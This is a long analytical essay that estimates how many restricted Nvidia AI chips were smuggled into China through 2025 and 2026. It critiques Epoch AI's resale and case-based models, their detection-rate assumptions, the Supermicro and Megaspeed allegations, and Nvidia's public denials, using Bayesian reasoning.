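Its main refinement concerns how sellers' sales vary together. CNAS drew one average and applied it to every seller. If a simulation instead draws each seller's sales separately, the high and low draws largely cancel. For 75 sellers with the CNAS sales range, the difference is very large:

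| How the simulation draws sales | Median total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for all sellers | 117,000 | 15,000 to 900,000 |
| Half of the variance shared, half individual | 150,000 | 36,000 to 660,000 |
| A separate draw for each seller | 200,000 | 140,000 to 270,000 |

The mean is about 200,000 in all three versions. With one draw, the mean depends heavily on a few runs in which every seller does very well, so the median is much lower.

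Epoch AI uses a version in between, with a shock common to the whole market and some variation for each seller. (The equal split in the table is only an illustration.) This is more realistic than either extreme, because a new American rule or a shortage of chips affects every seller at once, but some sellers are always bigger than others. Analysts therefore cannot get a precise total just by finding more sellers, because the shared uncertainty doesn't cancel.

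Epoch AI then adjusts for chips that never pass through a dealer, for example when a Chinese company arranges its own smuggling. It assumes that dealers and brokers handle 57% to 96% of smuggled chips, with a median of 82%. If they sold 100,000 chips, the total smuggled would be about 122,000 at a share of 82%, 104,000 at 96% and 175,000 at 57%.

The evidence for that range is thin. Epoch AI argues that China has a busy open market and that every known case of diversion went through middlemen. But middlemen have to attract customers, which makes them easier for reporters and investigators to find. Companies that buy for themselves have no reason to advertise and would be under-represented among known cases. If middlemen handled only 30% of the trade, their sale of 100,000 chips would imply 333,000 smuggled chips in total.

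The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It is higher than Zakaria's total partly because Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200. Epoch AI averages the resale estimate with one based on alleged cases to get its overall estimate of 660,000.

### Estimates from later in 2026

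Customs records can be used to estimate smuggling along one route without counting sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have to hide the destination when the servers leave Malaysia but have less reason to hide the origin when they reach China, where importing them breaks no export law. The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 77,000 chips at the price implied by the Financial Times figure.

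Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade records can also disagree because goods pass through Hong Kong or because customs officers classify them differently. An analyst could test for these other causes by comparing the same two countries' records for ordinary electronics, or for servers before the controls began.

Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumes for 2026 that smugglers will take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000. In Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast, 4% was the upper end of the 95% interval for 2025. The Institute's 4% is an assumption for comparing export policies, and the resulting chip count would grow with Nvidia's production even if smuggling did not.

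A much higher estimate appeared in November 2026. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, believes that restricted Nvidia hardware with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China, excluding the H20 and other compliant chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. In computing power, these are about 3.7 million and 2.1 million H100e, respectively. Most of that range is above the top of Epoch AI's resale interval, although the SemiAnalysis estimate probably includes chips smuggled in 2026.

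The conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, and these double the power needed per chip, the number of chips halves. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed a chip count or the mix of chip types. Its model tracks chip production and destinations, so the estimate may come from subtracting chips with known destinations from total production. In that case, small percentage errors in those totals could produce a much larger percentage error in the estimate.

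*Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. That is more than four times Epoch AI's April estimate of 466,000 chips. It also fits poorly with the group's customs-based finding that China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it made itself. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of roughly 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 2.2 million. Two million chips as powerful as the H100 would account for nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for Huawei's chips and lawful imports. One possible explanation is that the two million include many weaker chips, such as the H20.

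## Estimating smuggled AI chips from alleged cases

Epoch AI's other estimate starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers took out of lawful supply chains, rather than chips sold by dealers in China. Its researchers added up the chips in the alleged cases, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought likely to come to light. In the notation used earlier, T = r × D / p, where D is the alleged quantity, r is the genuine share of it and p is the detection rate.

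### The twelve cases

Epoch AI's list covers 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts that it knows failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
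| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | 19 |
| A college student | 6 | 2 |
| Published total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Because of rounding, the entries don't add up exactly to the totals. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the computing power, so the estimate depends mostly on how an analyst interprets them.

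The evidence for the other ten varies widely. The owner of Hao Global, a shell company in Texas, pleaded guilty in what prosecutors called the first conviction for smuggling AI technology, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors valued the scheme at more than $160 million, which would buy over 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China. The entry for "William", by contrast, is based on what a broker told reporters.

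### Supermicro

Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian buyer, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers. They give a definite value only for the servers diverted over a few weeks in spring 2025, which were worth at least $510 million, a fifth of the purchases. Epoch AI gets 141,000 H100e by assuming that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s, at roughly 2.5 H100e each. Counting only the $510 million would cut the entry to about 29,000 H100e.

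There are good reasons for a higher estimate. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore lets the diverted value vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, argues that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

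The allegations also describe how smugglers could deceive inspectors. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. Some were in a rented warehouse during a Supermicro audit in August 2025, and the group allegedly reused them for a Commerce Department inspection, moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

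Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, Supermicro's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and left its board. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena.

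Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that some diversion took place, but does not establish whether the amount was closer to $510 million or $2.5 billion.

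### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed entry is based on an incomplete audit. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the number diverted between zero and the 50,000 that Nvidia did not find.

Nvidia has since changed its account. According to Grunewald, the company said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, and Jensen Huang said it had counted every one. Nvidia has not published the number it found in those warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Because the Supermicro case allegedly involved replicas, a convincing count would need to match serial numbers to working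 chips.

The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not disclosed any charges.

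On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List. Suppliers therefore need an American licence to supply the company, and the department will probably refuse to grant one. It also listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba called that listing erroneous and denied that the subsidiary had ever diverted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

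Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with export controls. It announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, although his government was still investigating. Singapore is also investigating, and its prime minister said the authorities had released Alice Huang because they had no basis to prosecute her, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

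### Reworking the estimate by hand

The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two large cases are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of about 192,000. Epoch AI then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Applying the median reduces the total to about 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000 H100e.

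Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a 25% detection rate, that median implies about 130,000 genuine H100e among the alleged cases, so the simulation's discounts are probably a little steeper than these midpoints.

The following table shows how much the result depends on the two large cases, in thousands of H100e:

| Reading of the two cases | Supermicro | Megaspeed | Others | After 20% discount | Total at 25% detection |
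|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $510 million; nothing from Megaspeed | 29 | 0 | 30 | 47 | 190 |
| Low end of both ranges | 71 | 0 | 30 | 81 | 320 |
| Midpoints | 106 | 56 | 30 | 153 | 610 |
| High end of both ranges | 141 | 111 | 30 | 226 | 900 |

If Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips and the Supermicro midpoint is right, the total is about 435,000. A publicly verifiable inventory would therefore remove much of the uncertainty about the cases, but not about the detection rate, which can change the total much more.

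### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the 90% interval as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

The discrepancy affects only the low totals. With 153,000 genuine H100e, a rate of 80% gives 190,000 and a rate of 60% gives 255,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million either way. A rough calculation that combines the rate with the doubts about the cases gives a low end of about 155,000 with the wider range (10% to 80%) and 200,000 with the narrower one (10% to 60%). The published low end of 180,000 falls between these, so the range used in the simulation can't be determined from it.

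The case for comparing smuggling to fraud begins with company records. Greg Lui, a Californian server dealer charged in October 2026, allegedly shipped chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors cite bank records, emails, a purchase order and a packing list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

Chips are also durable, and many carry serial numbers, so investigators may find them long after they arrive. The Israeli security firm Lava used monitoring software to identify 32 restricted B300 chips inside China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

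One argument for comparing chip smuggling with drug smuggling is that the seller, broker and buyer all gain from the deal, so they have little reason to report it, whereas a defrauded investor has a reason to complain. Tax inspectors and securities regulators also work mostly under their own country's laws and can usually demand the records they need, but American investigators have little access in China, where the buyer of a smuggled server commits no offence. Singapore prosecutes fraud and breaches of its own laws but does not enforce unilateral American export controls, as Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* explains.

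Using rates from both kinds of offence gives very different totals:

| Comparison | Rate | Total from 153,000 genuine H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine seized worldwide in 2024, after one set of corrections | 38% | 400,000 |
| Corporate fraud | 33% | 460,000 |
| Tax evasion | 25% | 610,000 |
| People arrested over amphetamine-type drugs in Quebec | 12% | 1.3 million |
| Cocaine the Coast Guard removed at sea in 2017 | 8.2% | 1.9 million |

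The evidence from drug smuggling does not support a single low rate. The two cocaine figures are interdiction rates, not detection rates. The Quebec arrest rate is the closest match, though it counts people instead of quantities.

Large schemes that run through company accounts seem more comparable to fraud, and processors carried in a suitcase to drug smuggling. Suppose investigators detect 33% of the computing power that large schemes move and 10% of what small ones move. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases would then imply that large schemes moved about 390,000 H100e, and the ten smaller cases would imply 240,000 for small schemes. The total of 630,000 is close to the result from a single detection rate of 25%, but small schemes account for 38% of it, compared with 16% of the discounted list.

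### Other assumptions behind the rate

A detection rate borrowed from another crime can also measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled computing power that had come to light by April 2026. If a fraud rate counts offenders, and larger offenders are easier to find, the share detected by quantity will be higher. If it includes offences that surfaced many years later, the rate for recent smuggling should be lower. Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors brought charges about two years later.

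Luck matters too, because much of the list comes from two schemes. Suppose every large scheme has exactly a 25% chance of discovery, and investigators have discovered two. Dividing two by 25% gives an estimate of eight schemes. The chance of discovering exactly two is 31% if there are eight schemes, 21% if there are four, and 13% if there are 16, so a total of four or 16 would not be surprising. The range for the detection rate has to cover this luck as well as uncertainty about the rate itself.

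The resale estimate from Chinese dealers is a weak check on the detection rate. It suggests that smugglers moved 700,000 H100e, and 153,000 is 22% of that, very near Epoch AI's median. However, the estimate's interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million implies detection rates anywhere from 7% to 67%.

The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which Juniewicz analysed in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, allows a check on the Malaysian route. Epoch AI values Megaspeed's missing chips at about $1.7 billion. If half of them went to China from Malaysia, they would make up 27% of the gap, and if all of them did, 53%. These shares would be higher if other known cases used Malaysia or if part of the gap has a cause other than smuggling. They would be lower if neither country recorded some of the smuggled servers.

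### Averaging the two sides

Epoch AI combines the diversion estimate (median 530,000) with the resale estimate (median 700,000) by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either estimate's own interval.

Averaging the two estimates narrows the range because high and low draws partly cancel when they are independent, as they did for individual sellers. The narrower range is justified only if the estimates are independent measurements of the same quantity. If they share errors, much less cancels.

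The first row below is the published result. The other rows approximate the size of this effect by treating both estimates as lognormal and giving the diversion estimate 60% of the weight. The 60% is an assumption because Epoch AI does not state the exact figure.

| Method of combination | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published result | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Averaging independent draws | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million |
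| Averaging draws whose errors move together | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Choosing one estimate or the other at random | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

Independent draws reproduce the published figures almost exactly, so the model probably treats the two sides as independent or nearly so. They are not fully independent. Five cases, with only about 9,300 chips in total, are on both of Epoch AI's lists. The Financial Times' investigation of resale in 2025 may cover some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also based its assumption about the middlemen's share partly on the known diversion cases, so those cases directly affect the resale estimate.

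The truth is probably somewhere between the second and third rows, so Epoch AI looks too confident in considering it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The probability of a total below 300,000 is about 6% in the published distribution, about 15% if the errors move together, and about 20% on the diversion estimate alone.

### The published estimates side by side

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets where the forecasters published them. Epoch AI converted CNAS's estimate to H100e and ChinaTalk's to chips, and combined the two for the chip total in the last ChinaTalk row.

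| Source | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
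| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |
| Institute for Progress, in Expansión | 2026 | 276,000 (assumed) | not given |
| SemiAnalysis, converted from Tom's Hardware's figures | Recent years, to November 2026 | 1.5 to 2.1 million | 2.1 to 3.7 million |

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its model on CNAS's work, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

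Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also differ on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median is roughly a third of the computing power inside the country. ChinaTalk's median is 16% of a total that includes about a million H100e rented abroad, or about 25% if the rented chips are excluded.

SemiAnalysis's estimate conflicts most directly with the 25% detection rate. If smugglers moved 2.1 to 3.7 million H100e, the 153,000 from Epoch AI's discounted list are 4% to 7% of the total, although part of SemiAnalysis's total may date from 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis also claims the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion about the scale.

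Its method may depend on subtracting known owners' chips from total production, where errors can be very large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 its staff found they had not properly subtracted the chips of Oracle, a cloud company. The mistake had added about a million H100e to the world total. That was only about 5% of the total, but more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

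### Cases since April 2026

More allegations have appeared since Epoch AI compiled its list. By November 2026, the US government had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since President Trump took office, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The chip counts below assume eight chips per server, except for the rack in Shanghai, which held 72.

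| Case | Alleged quantity | Effect on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million, or about 8,500 chips | A new entry, though some shipments date from 2023 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 (about 590 chips) reached China | A new entry if the shipments date from 2025 |
| Two customers of Aperia, Singapore | 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips | Probably none, because the list already has 10,000 chips for Aperia |
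| A server rack in Shanghai | 72 chips | A very small new entry |
| Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport | 102 servers | None, because customs officers stopped them in 2026 |

The estimate for Lui uses prosecutors' example of 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty to charges in Singapore. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describes seizures that would count towards an interdiction rate but not towards chips that reached China.

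Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the Shanghai rack, traced the rack's serial numbers to a sample it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It says it had the necessary permits and has asked the customer to explain, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang. Gigabyte has not named the customer, so the discovery does not show where Megaspeed's own chips are.

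Epoch AI's list also lacks a criminal case in Georgia against three men, all presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy that began in 2023 and included an order worth more than $100 million, according to The Daily Signal. Epoch AI may have left the case out because an order doesn't show that chips were delivered.

Even if all these allegations are true, the new entries in the table come to fewer than 10,000 chips, about 6% of the list. A much larger allegation could greatly increase the list's total. The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India.

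That number alone exceeds the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. Grunewald cautions that it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. The overlap with the 50,000 missing chips may be small, because The Information describes H100s, H200s and some A100s, while Epoch AI thinks the missing chips are mostly from the newer Blackwell generation.

Suppose an analyst gives the report a 50% chance of being right and then applies the usual 20% discount. If each chip counts as one H100e, the report adds 96,000 to the genuine quantity, for a total of about 250,000. Dividing this by the earlier 25% detection rate would wrongly raise the estimate from 610,000 to a million. That rate covered what had come to light by April 2026, and the new report would itself have raised it. If the true total is 660,000, the rate is now 38%.

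The report should still raise the estimate somewhat. If smugglers had moved only 300,000 H100e in total and 153,000 were already known, the undiscovered 147,000 would be far too few to include a separate network of this size. A total of 1.5 million could easily include one. An analyst who believed the report would therefore have to rule out the lowest totals, even without knowing how many other networks exist.

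Some of the newest evidence comes from China. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, appears to rent banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. If researchers searched such documents systematically, without starting from American indictments, they could compile a second list of cases and count how many are already on Epoch AI's list.

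## What a list of detected cases can and cannot show

People make two mistakes with a list like Epoch AI's twelve chip cases. Some treat the known cases as nearly the whole problem because they assume investigators would have found any others, as Nvidia did in its public statements in 2025. Others multiply the known cases by a factor that nobody can source, a practice with a long history in drug policy.

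### The argument that few cases mean little smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody can hide one in a backpack, and that customers monitor themselves because they want to keep buying. In November he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). In December, reporters alleged that smugglers had built fake data centres to deceive inspectors. Nvidia replied that it had received no tips about such sites and that it pursued every tip (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*).

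Put as strongly as possible, the argument is:

1. Large-scale smuggling would leave traces, because the systems are heavy and expensive and pass through companies that keep records.
2. The people best placed to find those traces have looked. Nvidia checks customers' sites, and governments can demand documents.
3. They have proved very few cases.
4. So smugglers probably move few chips.

This argument deserves a serious answer because few outsiders know as much as Nvidia about who bought which chip, and an honest cloud company could lose its business if it lost its supply. The conclusion is also consistent with the low end of Epoch AI's range.

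The first premise is partly right, but weight does not reliably stop smuggling. Smugglers prefer eight-chip servers to the two-ton racks because the servers are easier to move covertly, according to the sources behind the fake data centre story. At least one of the racks still reached Shanghai. It left a trace, as the first premise predicts, but the trace was in a Chinese loan document. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg found it. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filing gave a serial number, which reporters entered into a public warranty database to identify the manufacturer and model.

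Self-monitoring works only for customers with something to lose. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case it describes, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. A shell company set up for a single order can take that profit and close.

The second premise assumes a much larger search than the US government ran. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that several of the largest alleged schemes ran through. The Commerce Department also moved slowly. It opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the department of delaying restrictions on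 the company despite repeated warnings. The November 2026 licensing rule covers four Southeast Asian countries, so officers there now have more to check.

The third premise depends on the word "proved". Suppose investigators find a quarter of all schemes, prosecutors have so far charged someone in half of those, and courts have convicted someone in a fifth of the charged cases. Proven cases are then 2.5% of all schemes. Courts are also slow. The trial of Supermicro's co-founder will not begin until March 2027, about two years after the alleged shipments.

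### When silence is evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a fruitless search should change an analyst's mind. Let d be the chance that the search would have found evidence by now if large-scale smuggling existed. If the search never produces false alarms, then:

odds of smuggling after the search = odds before × (1 − d)

An analyst who starts at 50% has odds of 1. If d is 90%, the odds fall to 0.1, a probability of about 9%. If d is 5%, they fall to 0.95, or about 49%.

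| Chance that the search would have found it (d) | Probability of smuggling, starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 43% | 75% |
| 5% | 49% | 79% |

The value of d depends on the size of the search and on how smugglers organise themselves. Suppose one officer covers 1,000 data centres and warehouses, visits 100 of them a year, and recognises diversion on half of the visits to sites where it has happened. The officer then has a 5% chance of catching any particular diversion site in a year. With 100 such sites, the officer will almost certainly catch at least one, but with three the chance is only 14%.

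A lack of detected cases is therefore good evidence against the existence of many independent smugglers, even when inspectors are scarce, but weak evidence against a few very large schemes. Nvidia's argument would have been strongest if chips moved in many small lots, but most of the computing power on Epoch AI's list allegedly moved in two large ones.

Smuggling had already been reported by May 2025. Reporters had interviewed dozens of Chinese dealers the previous summer. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the December 2026 hearing that Huang had denied there was any evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An interview with a dealer does not prove that the dealer has chips. But the interviews are evidence of widespread smuggling, because reporters are much more likely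 to find dozens of dealers if smuggling is common than if it is rare.

Outsiders also have to consider how likely the company was to issue a denial if smuggling was widespread. Huang was lobbying against export restrictions at the time, as Senators Banks and Warren pointed out in a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026). If a company would always deny knowledge of smuggling when there was none, and would deny it nine times in ten when there was some, a denial would lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of smuggling only from 50% to 47%. This does not require the company to lie, because it may not know about the smuggling.

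### What Huang told the Senate

Huang publicly acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's chips for the first time on 3 December 2026, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a supply chain that runs to "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia still had no evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled anything, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. He told one senator that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*.

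| Date | What Huang or Nvidia said | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Commerce opens its Megaspeed investigation, and Huang hears of it |
| May 2025 | "No evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Commerce asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list |
| August 2025 | | Smugglers allegedly show replica servers to Supermicro's auditors |
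| November 2025 | "No diversion" | |
| December 2025 | No tips about fake data centres | |
| March 2026 | | Prosecutors charge three people in the Supermicro case |
| December 2026 | Smuggling happens, but there is no evidence against Megaspeed | |

Megaspeed got onto the no-sell list because it obstructed Nvidia's checks. Huang testified that servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A blocked inspection is different evidence from one that finds nothing. If a company that diverts chips would block an inspection 60% of the time, and an honest one 10% of the time, perhaps to protect a client's privacy, then a blocked inspection multiplies the odds of diversion by six. An analyst who had put the probability of diversion at 20% should raise it to 60%.

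Nvidia evidently gave the refusal some weight, since it stopped selling to Megaspeed. It could reasonably do that on a suspicion too weak to justify a public accusation. But Nvidia had blacklisted a customer for hiding boxes, so it had some evidence of diversion, though far from proof, and "no diversion" was too strong a description five months later.

Huang defended the earlier statements as truthful and said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He may not have known much about those investigations. He could not recall when he learned of the blacklisting, and said he had heard the details only that week. Lawmakers said he had portrayed the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. A chief executive can sincerely report that there are no warning signs if nobody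 is clearly responsible for collecting them.

Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). That could be true whether smugglers had moved 10,000 chips or a million, because it concerns Nvidia's beliefs about its customers. His claim that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero", which Warren challenged in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), could also be true despite smuggling. A share calculated from Nvidia's own sales can reach zero while smuggled chips keep arriving.

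Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on export controls. If these people search well, d will rise, and a 2028 report of finding nothing would deserve more weight than the 2025 one.

### How far one disclosure moves the total

Bloomberg's report on Megaspeed's missing chips multiplied the total computing power on Epoch AI's list, and the Supermicro indictment doubled it a few months later.

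The next table shows what an analyst would have estimated at each stage by taking Epoch AI's entries as listed, applying its 20% discount for inaccurate reports, and dividing by a fixed detection rate of 25%. A few of the small cases may have become known later than the first row implies, but they are too small to change the estimates much.

| Cases known | H100e on the list | Estimated total at a fixed 25% | Share detected if the true total is 660,000 |
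|---|---|---|---|
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 96,000 | 4% |
| Plus Megaspeed | 141,000 | 450,000 | 17% |
| Plus Supermicro | 282,000 | 900,000 | 34% |

The estimate rises more than ninefold only because the share of chips detected changes, as it would if The Information's report proved right. The number of chips moved in 2024 and 2025 stays the same.

The smaller cases, which average about 3,000 H100e, gave little warning of the two large ones, which average 126,000. When a few very large cases make up most of a total, analysts learn little about it from the small ones, however many they collect. In the autumn of 2025 an analyst might reasonably have doubted that anyone could divert 80,000 chips through one buyer. If the allegations are true, the indictment shows that this is possible, and inspectors can learn from it which methods to look for.

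A list of two large detected schemes does not show whether a third of similar size exists. If only two exist and investigators have an 80% chance of finding each, they would find both 64% of the time, and the known cases could well be most of the problem. At a 25% chance each, they would find both only 6% of the time, so it would be more natural to suppose that several others exist. Choosing between these views requires knowing the detection rate, which the list does not show.

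### Mythical numbers

The opposite mistake got its name from the policy analyst Max Singer, whose *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1971) examined the common claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole $2 billion to $5 billion of property a year. The calculation seemed reasonable. It assumed that the city had 100,000 addicts who each spent $30 a day on heroin, or about $1.1 billion a year in all. Since a dealer in stolen goods pays about a quarter of their value, addicts would have to steal more than $4 billion of goods a year.

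Singer then added up all the shoplifting, home burglary and theft from people in New York. Even blaming addicts for all of it, Singer reached only about $330 million. The upper end of the popular figure was more than ten times too high, and officials had repeated it without making this check.

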